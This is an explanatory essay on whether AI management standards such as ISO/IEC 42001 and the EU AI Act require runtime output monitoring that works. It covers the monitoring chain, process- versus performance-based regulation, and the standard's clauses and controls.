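# Do AI management standards require runtime output monitoring that works?

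## What runtime output monitoring is and how a rule can require it

Runtime output monitoring means checking what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces while people are using it, so that a person or program finds bad outputs and acts on them. Organisations that run chatbots or automated decision systems do it to catch errors that testing missed. Several sets of rules now call for some kind of monitoring. The best known are ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI in organisations, and the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. Whether such texts require a working monitor or only a document describing one depends on what "monitoring" means and on the form the requirement takes.

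*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "monitoring" for any type of measurement of a system in operation and sorts it into six categories, ranging from security to effects on society at large. This definition is so broad that an organisation can monitor its AI diligently without examining any of its outputs. The report also found that best practices, and even a common vocabulary, are at an early stage.

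### A customer-service assistant

Suppose a company's website has an AI assistant that answers 100,000 customer messages a day, and 500 of those answers, or one in 200, are bad. Some are false, such as a refund deadline that does not exist. A few could hurt someone, such as wrong advice about mixing two cleaning products. Much of the difficulty of monitoring comes from the company not knowing how many answers are bad.

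The company in this example is invented, but real companies have had the same problem. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares and was told that he could claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy required customers to apply before booking, and it refused to pay. According to *Businesses liable for AI chatbot mistakes*, a news report from the Australian Computer Society (ACS), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for the advice. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports a similar, later ruling in Germany, where the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held two doctors responsible, as managing directors of their company, after its website chatbot falsely called them specialists in aesthetic medicine. A customer brought the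 first case and a consumer organisation brought the second. A company with a working monitor would hope to find such false answers before an outsider takes them to court.

### Neighbouring practices

The company in the example very likely already has a dashboard for uptime and performance monitoring, which shows whether the service is up, how fast it responds and how many requests end in an error. If the service invents a refund deadline and delivers it in under a second, this dashboard records a successful request.

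It probably keeps logs too. A monitor needs the records that event logging stores, but the bad answers in a log of 100,000 exchanges go unidentified unless someone or something examines it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends recording the documents the system retrieved, the version of the model and the results of any safety detector, as well as prompts and replies. Without the retrieved documents, an engineer who finds the false deadline cannot tell whether the model made it up or copied it from an outdated policy page.

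Testing before release is necessary, but it differs from runtime monitoring. Testers work in controlled conditions with a finite set of questions, and customers will use the system in other conditions and ask other questions. The same model can also give different answers to the same question, as Rao and colleagues point out, so a test passed in March is weak evidence about a particular reply in June.

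Periodic review of aggregate data, such as a monthly report on complaints and satisfaction scores, is different from runtime monitoring. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, distinguish monitoring from auditing by timing. Monitoring runs continuously and detects a violation while the system is operating, whereas auditing mostly looks back over the record. They also observe that running a monitor over old logs turns it into an auditor, so owning the software is little evidence of which job a company uses it for. Looking back is useful, but it comes too late for the customer who has already mixed the cleaning products. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting psychologically risky chatbot replies, places the checking of individual responses between tests done before release and studies of bad outcomes, which arrive after the harm has built up.

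Filters, which block or rewrite an output before the user sees it, are the hardest to separate from monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering, logging, flagging, shutdown and failsafes as distinct things an operator can do with a running system, yet Alamdari and colleagues include blocking within monitoring. Their "intervening" monitors estimate whether an upcoming output will break a rule and, if the risk is too high, generate a new answer, add a reminder to the prompt or hand the question to a safer model. It seems sensible to count a filter as a monitor with an automatic response if it records what it stopped and passes that information on. If it silently discards bad answers, the company doesn't learn about the faulty policy page that keeps producing them. Such a filter also does nothing about the bad answers it fails to recognise, which still reach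 customers.

### The monitoring chain

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which a second model reads the output as the first model produces it and gives a running score for how likely it is to be safe. The operator sets a threshold in advance, using examples already labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below the threshold. The alarm can then halt the answer, call in a stronger checker or send the case to a person.

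A monitor can wrongly flag an acceptable output or miss a bad one. Its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs it flags, and its detection rate is the share of bad outputs it flags. Raising the threshold makes the monitor catch more bad outputs but also interrupt more acceptable ones. Schirmer and colleagues also measure delay, which is how far through a bad output the monitor gets before flagging it. They warn that a monitor that misses real problems creates a false sense of security.

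All of these measures stop at the alarm. For the customer, the alarm is only worth something if the steps on either side of it work, and there are four steps in all:

1. **Record.** The system captures the output, with enough context to judge it.
2. **Detect.** A person or program recognises that the output is bad.
3. **Alert.** The finding reaches someone, or something, with the power to act.
4. **Respond in time.** That person or program stops, corrects or withdraws the output before the harm is done, or at least while it is still small.

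The share of all bad outputs that the company deals with is *r × d × a × t*, where *r* is the share of bad outputs that the system records, *d* the share of those that it detects, *a* the share of detections that reach someone able to act, and *t* the share of those alerts that lead to action in time. In a hypothetical but plausible case, the system records 95 per cent of bad outputs and detects 80 per cent of those, 90 per cent of the detections reach someone able to act, and half of those alerts are handled in time. The company then deals with about 34 per cent of bad outputs. That is 171 of the 500 bad answers a day, which leaves the other 329 unaddressed even though the detector catches four in five of the recorded bad answers.

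The result can never be better than the weakest step, and if any step is at zero, so is the result. Here, handling more alerts in time helps more than improving the detector. Improving the detector from 80 to 95 per cent raises the daily total from 171 to about 203, while handling 80 per cent of alerts in time instead of half, with the same detector, raises it to about 274.

The steps also affect one another. With a false alarm rate of 2 per cent, the same company would face some 1,900 false alarms a day as well as its 380 real ones, and a small team of reviewers would be slow to reach the answer about cleaning products. What counts as "in time" also depends on the error. Correcting a wrong refund deadline the next morning may be quick enough, provided the customer has not yet spent money because of it. Dangerous advice may need to be stopped before it appears on the screen.

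Practitioners report problems with recording, detection and response. In 2025, Rao and colleagues ran workshops with about 200 outside experts, as well as staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Participants said it was difficult to keep logs across systems whose parts sit in different places. They also lacked reliable reference answers to judge outputs against, which weakens detection. One participant said it was unclear what to do after someone found an anomaly. The survey of language-model vulnerabilities also lists missing incident response as one of the ways these systems fail, and it recommends written procedures specific to them, including how to roll back a model.

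Any standard or law on runtime output monitoring can be tested by asking whether it requires an organisation to carry out all four steps in the chain, and whether it sets any level of performance that the steps must reach.

### Three ways to write the rule

A regulator who wants the company to monitor its assistant can write the rule in different ways. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide an organisation's activity into planning, acting and output, and classify rules by the stage they apply to. Scholars of regulation still use this distinction.

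A rule can prescribe the means, which Coglianese and Lazer call technology-based regulation. For the assistant, it might read: *the company shall pass every answer through an automated content classifier and keep the results for six months.* An inspector can check this in an afternoon. But a company complies just as fully with a hopeless classifier as with an excellent one, and the rule will still require classifiers after somebody has invented something better.

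A rule can instead prescribe a management process: *the company shall assess the risk of harmful answers, decide how to monitor for them, document its procedures and review them every year.* Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation, and a rule of this kind is a process requirement. It leaves the decisions to the people who know the system best, including the decision about how well the monitoring must work.

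The third option is to prescribe a result: *when an independent tester feeds known bad answers through the live service, the company shall flag at least 90 per cent of them and correct or withdraw those within ten minutes, while flagging no more than 1 per cent of acceptable answers.* The figures are illustrative. This is performance-based regulation, or an outcome-based requirement. The regulator sets the goal and the firm chooses how to meet it, an idea that *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces back to the Code of Hammurabi. The test in this rule is called a seeded test because it uses planted bad answers. It measures the monitor's performance, not harm to customers directly. Coglianese and Lazer's framework allows this kind of stand-in for the social result as long as the two are well correlated.

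In their analysis, the right style of rule for a problem depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result and how alike the regulated firms are. A performance rule is workable when measurement is cheap, and prescribing the means is workable when firms are alike and their technology is stable. When neither condition holds, the case for management-based rules is strong. AI assistants seem to fit this last case, because an airline, a bank and a clinic need to catch quite different mistakes, their models change often, and nobody has a count of the 500 bad answers. This is a serious argument for process requirements, but it depends on the measurement being difficult. If a seeded test turns out to be a cheap and reliable substitute, much of the argument no longer holds.

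A process requirement can also demand more than its name suggests. Coglianese and Lazer's main example is the food-safety regime HACCP (Hazards Analysis and Critical Control Points). A meat plant must find the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, and check the limits at a stated frequency. When a reading exceeds a limit, the plant must find the cause, fix it and keep the affected product off the market. The plant chooses the limits, but it has to carry out every step of something very like the monitoring chain, and government inspectors may take their own samples. The Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals that they also describe is a management-based rule too, but it required firms only to plan reductions in their use of such chemicals, not to follow the plans. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that where a regulator cannot secure implementation, firms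 will probably not carry out costly plans in ways that serve the public.

### Standards, certificates and product law

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation plans, runs, checks and improves its work. It has the same structure as the standards for quality (ISO 9001), the environment (ISO 14001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition, reproduces its definitions. The organisation sets its own AI objectives, and "effectiveness" is the extent to which it carries out what it planned and achieves the results it planned. A company that plans to read 50 of its assistant's answers a month, and reads them, does well by that definition regardless of what the other three million answers contain. If the company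 had instead planned to catch nine in ten bad answers, it would have set itself a much harder target.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies, and accreditation bodies may vouch for the competence of those bodies. ISO's *What’s the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* explains that certification is possible only against a standard that contains requirements rather than guidance. The AI management standard contains requirements.

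The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and ISO have themselves addressed what such a certificate is worth to a customer. Their joint statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, stresses that the quality standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, "not for its products". The companion statement, *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 14001*, adds that the environmental standard defines no specific performance criteria and that a certificate does not necessarily mean the holder can prevent accidents. Both statements still expect certification to have practical effects. The ISO 9001 statement, for example, expects a certified organisation to monitor and control the characteristics of its product and to correct faults, including those found after delivery.

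A product law sets requirements for the product itself. It might require a car to pass a crash test, however well or badly its maker is managed. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, draws a similar contrast between the two main AI texts. The EU AI Act is binding and sets requirements for AI systems and for the parties that supply or use them. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary and covers the organisation's processes. Its certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. But a text's legal force doesn't determine the form of its rules. The AI Act is a product law that also includes a process requirement, since it requires a risk-management system for high-risk AI systems.

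## Three views of what monitoring rules should demand

Standards and product laws can both contain process requirements, so the argument about how to write monitoring rules applies to both. Some scholars hold that a duty to plan, check and improve suits AI better than fixed rules, and that firms can be made to take it seriously. Sceptics expect such a duty to produce little besides paperwork. A third view is that the rule should state how well the monitoring must work and require someone to measure this.

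### The case for process requirements

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply Coglianese and Lazer's 2003 theory of management-based regulation to AI. The leash is their metaphor for a legal duty on the firm to keep managing its system. A leash lets a dog explore, but it protects passers-by only while a person holds the other end. A guardrail works unattended, but whoever installs it must know where the road runs. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI travels along too many roads and that the roads keep changing.

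Coglianese and Crum base their argument on the variety of AI systems and their uses. AI steers cars, ranks social media posts and sorts job applications, and the harms it can cause range from collisions to discrimination. Developers keep reconfiguring their systems, and people use general-purpose language models for whatever they can think of. A regulator who writes a fixed rule must cover all of this while knowing less than the firms do. They give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model may still learn to discriminate from zip codes, and the ban may keep its developers from discovering the problem.

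Under their alternative, the firm must record what its system is for and how it might fail, adopt procedures against those failures, watch for new ones after release and revise its plan. Regulators could inspect the records, and outside auditors could examine the plan. A riskier system, or one with a bad history, would face stricter requirements, such as more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or regulatory approval of the plan.

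Inspectors can enforce a duty to check that a safeguard works, at least where there is something to sample. After a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people at Bhopal, India, in 1984, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. The worker-safety rule they adopted in 1992 requires firms to analyse what could go wrong in each hazardous process and to write operating procedures. As Coglianese and Lazer explain, firms must certify those procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. Under a similar environmental rule, inspectors can arrive unannounced and check whether a plant follows its own plan. In food safety, a meat plant must evaluate whether its plan works, and regulators can find the plant in violation either because the plan falls short or because the plant shipped contaminated food.

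Planning may also change a firm's behavior without much enforcement. Coglianese and Lazer point out that firms overlook improvements that would pay for themselves, because looking for them costs more than managers expect to gain. A rule that requires firms to look removes this obstacle. A company that has to study its assistant's errors may find that half of them come from an outdated policy page and correct it the same day. Other improvements will cost the firm more than they save, and Coglianese and Lazer accept that for those the regulator may have to require action as well as analysis.

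Some of the best evidence comes from 14 US states that adopted laws during the 1990s requiring industrial plants to plan how they would reduce toxic chemical use. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compares plants in these states with plants elsewhere as a natural experiment, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Toxic releases fell further at plants subject to the laws, and those plants were more likely to cut pollution at its source. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash report an estimate from Bennear's companion work that plants under the laws made reductions nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) larger than those at comparable plants elsewhere. These results are impressive because, at least in Massachusetts, the law required only planning.

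But the plants in Bennear's data, whether or not a planning law covered them, already had to report their releases to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory, and Bennear used those reports to measure the laws' effect. Nobody keeps a comparable count of bad AI outputs. Coglianese and Crum mention a repository of AI incidents run by AIAAIC, a private initiative, but reporting to it is voluntary. Even a compulsory count needs checking. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention programmes, found that when a programme improved regulators' ability to monitor polluters, reported releases could go up or down, depending on whether regulators could verify the figures.

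The other studies that Coglianese and Nash review are less encouraging:

- Richard Andrews and collaborators surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities. Those that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer demanded it reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than facilities without a system, but no significant difference in other areas. The facilities assessed their own performance.
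- Jason Scott Johnston examined a voluntary US programme for metal finishers that began in 1998. Some 300 firms joined and could show lower environmental impacts than in 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme existed.
- Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson studied the clean-up of the Charles River in Boston, where a government initiative focused managers' attention on water quality. They credited much of the success to the inspections and enforcement that came with it.

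Coglianese and Nash conclude that the effects of management-based strategies range from clearly positive to nonexistent. They want governments to consider these strategies more seriously, but do not think the results are large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them. Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, likewise call the gains from flexible regulation "marginal and at times only potential". These are modest claims from scholars who helped to develop and test the idea. Coglianese and Crum report a more favourable result in food safety, where illness fell after regulators introduced mandatory hazard planning.

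Coglianese and Crum also concede that without continuing oversight, firms may merely "go through the motions", and they call for audits by regulators or third parties. One of their own examples shows why such oversight matters. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her. The human driver, who was there to monitor the system and take over if it failed, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more night-time testing. They may be right, but the company already had a monitoring arrangement that would have looked sound on paper, with a named person responsible for responding.

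### The case that process requirements produce paperwork

Sceptics think process requirements normally produce superficial compliance, because of the incentives they create. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this pattern in 1977 and called it decoupling. Organisations adopt the formal structures that outsiders expect, since this earns trust and resources, but keep those structures separate from daily work. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. Firms then have a reason to build systems that are easy to audit, whether or not they do much good.

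This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a certificate for AI management would earn the customer-service company an extra €500,000 a year in profit from clients who insist on one. Writing the monitoring procedures and going through the audit costs €50,000, so the certificate is worth having. A monitor that works, with reviewers on duty at night, costs another €400,000 and would save the company €100,000 a year in complaints and compensation. Most of the remaining harm falls on customers who never trace it back to the assistant.

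Whether the company buys the working monitor depends on the auditor. If an auditor has a 10 per cent chance of noticing that the monitor does not work, and would then withhold the certificate, a working monitor avoids an expected loss of €50,000. Adding the €100,000 in savings brings its value to €150,000, far less than its price. A manager going by these figures will pay for the procedures and economise on the monitor. In general, the safeguard is worth buying only if *c* < *h* + *pV*, where *c* is its cost, *h* the harm to the firm that it prevents, *p* the chance that an auditor notices its absence and *V* the value of the certificate. In this example, *p* would have to exceed 60 per cent.

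The figures are invented, and a firm that cares about its customers or its reputation may buy the monitor anyway. Robert Kagan's study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, which Coglianese and Nash also describe, found that managers' commitment varied widely. Some were "true believers" who went well beyond the law, while others were "environmental laggards" who resisted even their basic obligations. The committed firms had better environmental results. If commitment produces these results, requiring a management system may not improve the laggards, because a firm can adopt the system without becoming more committed.

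Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, turn similar reasoning into a mathematical model. A vendor first chooses how open to inspection its AI system will be and how much effort to put into preventing harm. It can sell the system only if openness reaches a minimum, which represents a certificate or a buyer's checklist. The deployer who uses the system then chooses how closely to monitor it. A regulator can penalise the vendor for harm only when there is evidence, and the amount of evidence depends on the vendor's openness and the deployer's monitoring.

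In this model the vendor meets the minimum and stops, because further openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely. Its effort to prevent harm is

*e* = (*F*/*k*) × (*H* + Δ)

up to the point where no harm remains. *F* is the scale of the penalty and *k* the cost of prevention. *H* measures the vendor's exposure through evidence that it and the deployer generate, and Δ the exposure that independent auditors add. If the deployer would find it expensive to switch to another vendor, evidence of a fault is less useful to it, so it monitors less. *H* then falls, and the vendor's effort falls with it. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor satisfies the visible requirement while preventing less harm than would be best for society.

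In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, harm has a probability of 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing, and eliminating it would be best for society. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces the probability only to 37 per cent. Lower switching costs bring it down to 27 per cent, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. They chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the example shows how paper compliance could arise but not how common it is.

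The formula also gives some support to process requirements. *H* rises with the minimum level of openness, so a stricter minimum leads to more prevention. In the example, raising the minimum from 0.2 to about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 would eliminate the harm without independent audits or monitoring by the deployer, provided the vendor still found the sale worthwhile. The model is therefore a strong argument against requiring documents that help nobody detect a failure, but a much weaker one against process requirements that generate usable evidence, such as logs that a regulator can read.

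A firm can also comply in good faith with a standard that requires little. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes this point about ISO 14001, the environmental standard. ISO 14001 requires a system that the firm can use to work towards obeying the law and seek improvements, but it does not require full compliance with existing law.

AI agents carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, which makes the timing of oversight a problem too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version, installed at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered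 live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that the original agent's problems ran through its whole period of operation rather than coming from one erroneous output. They argue that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to supervise such systems or to intervene when necessary. An annual review, for example, would have found the vending machine's losses long after they occurred. They also warn that the EU AI Act relies on standards and codes of practice that industry helps to write, which could dilute the limits it places on agents.

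### The case for measured results

If a rule lets a firm choose its own level of safety, a firm with the incentives just described will choose a low one. The obvious remedy is to set the level in the rule. Support for this comes partly from the general theory of regulation. Coglianese and Lazer, who are usually cited in favour of process requirements, hold that where a government can monitor the relevant outputs, performance rules will generally cost less for the same benefit than rules prescribing a technology, because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply. Many participants at the conference behind Coglianese and Nash's article went further. They thought the largest environmental gains required heavy investment, doubted that management-based strategies alone could produce it, and saw a need for mandatory technologies or stringent performance standards. For the customer-service company,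 reviewers on duty at night are one such investment.

Much of the argument against guardrails also does not apply to a rule that sets only a performance level. Coglianese and Crum count mandatory performance levels as guardrails, but a rule that a monitor must catch 90 per cent of planted bad answers lets the company choose the design and change it later. A regulator could set a higher figure for a clinic than for a cinema, much as Coglianese and Crum want a stronger leash for a more dangerous dog.

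Measurement also changes the firm's calculation. Suppose the certificate depends on a yearly seeded test that a non-working monitor has a 95 per cent chance of failing. A working monitor then protects the company from an expected loss of €475,000 and saves it the same €100,000 in complaints and compensation, so it is worth buying at €400,000. Independent audits have the same effect in Burnat and Davidson's model, where they are the strongest single intervention, though only if the auditors have real access and regulators act on what they find. They warn that an audit can become a ceremony, since auditors and their clients may both benefit from the appearance of rigour.

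A legislator could also penalize the harm itself. In the model, this kind of liability increases prevention however little evidence the vendor releases. Real liability law is less direct. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and do not require proof of fault, but claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A person who follows bad advice from a chatbot may struggle to prove that causal link.

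Defenders of process requirements reply that results are hard to measure. Coglianese and Crum argue that the outputs that matter may be too many to list, too vague to define or practically impossible for an outside regulator to monitor. They make an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks. For instance, a regulator can give a car with AI-assisted brakes the same test as any other car. A customer-service assistant falls in between. The company knows its refund deadline, so a tester can mark an answer about the deadline right or wrong. But the assistant probably runs on a general-purpose model, and customers will ask it things that no tester thought of, perhaps which cleaning products they can mix.

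Agents are an even harder case. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act's proxies for performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) fit agents poorly. It is not obvious which of the vending machine's discounts a tester should have planted as the bad one.

Companies can also game measured targets. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A company could similarly tune its monitor to catch the kinds of bad answers that testers tend to plant. A single target can also be too strict for some firms and too lax for others, as Coglianese and Lazer note of uniform performance standards in general.

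These objections are strong, but some of them apply to process requirements too. A duty to check that monitoring is effective depends on the firm having some way to measure effectiveness. If the firm can measure it well enough to satisfy its own managers, an outsider with the same access probably could too. The remaining dispute is over who runs the test and who sets the pass mark. If nobody can measure effectiveness, the sceptics are right that the duty amounts to paperwork.

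### The facts in dispute

The camps disagree less than their metaphors suggest. Coglianese and Crum would accept a few fixed rules alongside their leash approach, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to self-harm. Burnat and Davidson do not claim that any single instrument is enough. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts.

One question is whether the texts' requirement to "monitor the system" means that a company must show that it catches bad outputs, or only that it must have a procedure and follow it. If the wording requires proof of effectiveness, sceptics have less reason to criticise the rules and should direct their criticism at enforcement. If it requires only a procedure, a company can comply honestly with a monitor that misses most bad outputs.

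What auditors check also matters. An auditor who feeds a bad answer through the live system and waits to see who responds will soon discover that a monitor does not work, while one who only reads the procedure and interviews the manager responsible may never find out. In the certificate example, the result depended on whether the chance of discovery was nearer 10 per cent or 95.

The camps also disagree about whether compliance makes anyone safer. The pollution studies have mixed results, and the AI Act can't yet provide better evidence because EU lawmakers have postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Information security is a closer comparison than toxic chemicals, because firms have long held certificates for their security management systems while attackers tried to breach their defences.

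The case for requiring measured results depends on whether anyone can measure output monitoring well enough to write a number into a rule. Competent judges would have to agree on which outputs are bad, and a monitor's score on planted examples would have to predict how well it handles real ones. The score would also have to stay valid for a reasonable time after the company changes its model.

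## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Whether ISO/IEC 42001 requires a monitor that works depends largely on the verbs it uses. Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. A company that ignores a requirement risks losing its certificate, but it can depart from a recommendation for its own reasons.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets out its requirements in Clauses 4 to 10 and Annex A. The clauses apply to every organisation that seeks a certificate, and they deal with management: leadership, planning, resources, operation, evaluation and improvement. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures against particular risks, and an organisation may leave out those it does not need. Annex B gives guidance on each control. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition, like the international text it reproduces, labels Annex B "normative", which usually means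 binding. But Clause 6.1.3 requires an organisation only to consider the guidance. Annex B also repeats nearly all the controls with "should" in place of "shall", and it allows an organisation to modify the guidance or substitute its own method without justifying the change.

### The controls on monitoring and logs

Control A.6.2.6 is the one that explicitly covers monitoring. The organisation "shall define and document the necessary elements" for the ongoing operation of its AI system. At the minimum, these "should include system and performance monitoring", along with repairs, updates and support. Defining and documenting the elements is therefore mandatory, while including monitoring among them is recommended. An auditor could reasonably cite the phrase "at the minimum" to object to a description of operations that leaves monitoring out, but even on that reading, only the description must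 include monitoring.

Some other controls have stronger verbs than A.6.2.6, which contains neither "implement" nor "ensure". Control A.7.2 requires an organisation to "define, document and implement" its processes for managing development data, and A.7.4 requires it to ensure that its data meet the quality requirements it has set. The wording of A.6.2.6 is still fairly typical, since 25 of the 38 controls require the organisation to document something.

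Clause 3.20 adds little by defining monitoring as "determining the status of a system, a process or an activity". A dashboard showing that the customer-service assistant is online determines its status, so it plausibly counts as system monitoring even while the assistant is inventing refund deadlines. It is harder to argue that the dashboard monitors performance, because the standard defines performance as a measurable result, and a note explains that this includes the results of using the AI system.

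Control A.6.2.8 covers recording, the first step of the monitoring chain. The organisation must determine when the system should keep event logs, and the minimum is whenever the system is in use. The control does not specify which events to log. According to the guidance in B.6.2.8, a log can include the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside its intended range. A log of times and error codes would satisfy the control, although nobody could find a false refund deadline in it. A log that stores only out-of-range outputs depends on the detection step, because something must first recognise those outputs as out of range.

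Annex B comes much closer to runtime output monitoring. Under B.6.2.6, monitoring can check whether the system performs as expected with production data, which for the assistant means customers' real questions. It can also detect drift, where a system gets worse without being altered because the incoming data or what counts as a right answer has changed. For example, a new refund policy would cause drift in an assistant that still relies on the old one. For systems that keep learning in use, the wording is firmer, and the organisation "should" monitor whether the system still meets its design goals.

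The same guidance recommends performance criteria with acceptable values. Its example is the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

For a monitor, *TP* is the number of bad outputs it flags, *FP* the number of acceptable outputs it flags, and *FN* the number of bad outputs it misses. A perfect monitor scores 1. The assistant's monitor in the earlier example flagged 380 of the 500 daily bad answers and raised about 1,900 false alarms, so its score is 760 / 2,780, or about 0.27. Cutting the false alarms to 190 would raise the score to 0.71, even if the monitor caught no more bad answers. The formula gives missing a bad answer about cleaning products the same weight as raising a false alarm.

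Annex B leaves the organisation to decide what F1 value is good enough, after considering expert advice, the expectations of those affected and how well the work went without AI. A company could choose 0.25 or 0.9 and still follow the example. The guidance discusses the F1 value of the AI system itself and does not suggest setting one for the monitor that watches it.

One sentence in B.6.2.6 comes close to describing a seeded test. It says that some performance assessments can require "controlled introduction of erroneous or spurious data" to see how performance changes. This tests how the AI system handles bad inputs, not whether anyone catches its bad outputs. A company could easily extend the idea to outputs, but the standard requires neither test.

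For response, the last step of the chain, B.6.2.6 recommends processes for handling and repairing errors. B.6.2.7, on technical documentation, suggests a plan for managing failures, which could include returning to an earlier version or switching off features. It also suggests written procedures on which events to monitor and how staff should prioritise and review the logs. A company that followed all these suggestions would have most of a working chain, but none of them includes a time limit.

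### People who check the outputs

The controls on using AI systems also require documentation and leave most of the substance to the guidance. A.9.2 requires the organisation to define and document its processes for responsible use, and A.9.3 requires it to identify and document its objectives. B.9.3 recommends deciding where human oversight belongs. It lists measures this can include, which together cover detection, alert and response: reviewers who check the system's outputs and have authority to override its decisions, monitoring of the accuracy of outputs, and reports of concerns about them.

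The effectiveness of such oversight depends on how many outputs the reviewers read. A person who spends 30 seconds on each answer can read 960 in an eight-hour day, so reading all of the assistant's 100,000 daily answers would take more than 100 reviewers. Most companies will read a sample instead, and Annex B doesn't specify how large it should be. If one answer in 200 is bad, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen answers a month has a 78 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

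Two other controls are stronger. The first, A.9.4, requires the organisation to use the AI system in line with its intended uses and accompanying documentation. If the supplier's instructions make human review a condition of use, the organisation must provide it. However, the supplier decides what the instructions contain, and it may leave out expensive conditions to avoid putting off customers.

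A.8.3 requires the organisation to provide a way for outsiders to report adverse impacts, not just a document describing one. Such a channel can detect bad answers, but it relies on customers to recognise them. Jake Moffatt had no reason to report Air Canada's chatbot when it gave him wrong information about the bereavement discount, because he believed it.

### How an organisation can leave a control out

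Annex A states that organisations need not use all its controls and can design their own. Under Clause 6.1.3, the organisation assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs to treat them, and compares its choice with Annex A to check that it has not overlooked a necessary control. It then produces a statement of applicability, listing the controls it has adopted and justifying each inclusion and exclusion. It may exclude a control because the risk assessment found it unnecessary, or because no law or other external rule requires it. Finally, the designated managers approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

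The organisation also decides what risk is acceptable, because clause 6.1.1 requires it to set its own criteria. Clause 6.1.2 sets some limits by requiring a process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". The assessment must estimate a realistic likelihood where applicable, and must consider consequences for individuals and society as well as for the company. The company with the assistant therefore cannot omit dangerous advice from its assessment on the ground that customers would bear the harm, but it can record the risk, rate it as tolerable and have a manager sign off on it.

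To exclude A.6.2.6, this company would have to make the awkward written argument that an assistant answering 100,000 messages a day needs no defined arrangements for operation or monitoring. It has little reason to try, since it can adopt the control and satisfy it with a modest procedure. The standard requires a written justification for excluding a control, but not for departing from the guidance on how to implement it well. The statement of applicability will list A.6.2.6 as included whether or not the company follows that guidance.

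### The clauses on effectiveness

The main clauses give less support than the text discussed so far to the sceptics' view that process requirements produce paperwork. Under clause 8.1, the organisation must implement the controls it has chosen for operation, and their effectiveness "shall be monitored". Under clause 8.3, it must carry out its risk treatment plan and "verify its effectiveness". If a treatment does not work, the organisation must review it and update the plan.

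These duties go further than Annex A, and they mean that ISO/IEC 42001 requires more than documents. Suppose the company's plan names output monitoring as the control against false answers. If the company writes the procedure but never switches the monitor on, it breaches clause 8.1 because it has not implemented the control. If it switches the monitor on but never checks whether it catches anything, it breaches both 8.1 and 8.3.

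Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, when, and by which methods, "to ensure valid results". The organisation must keep evidence of the results and evaluate how well the management system performs. Internal auditors check whether the organisation has effectively implemented the system, and top management reviews trends in the measurements.

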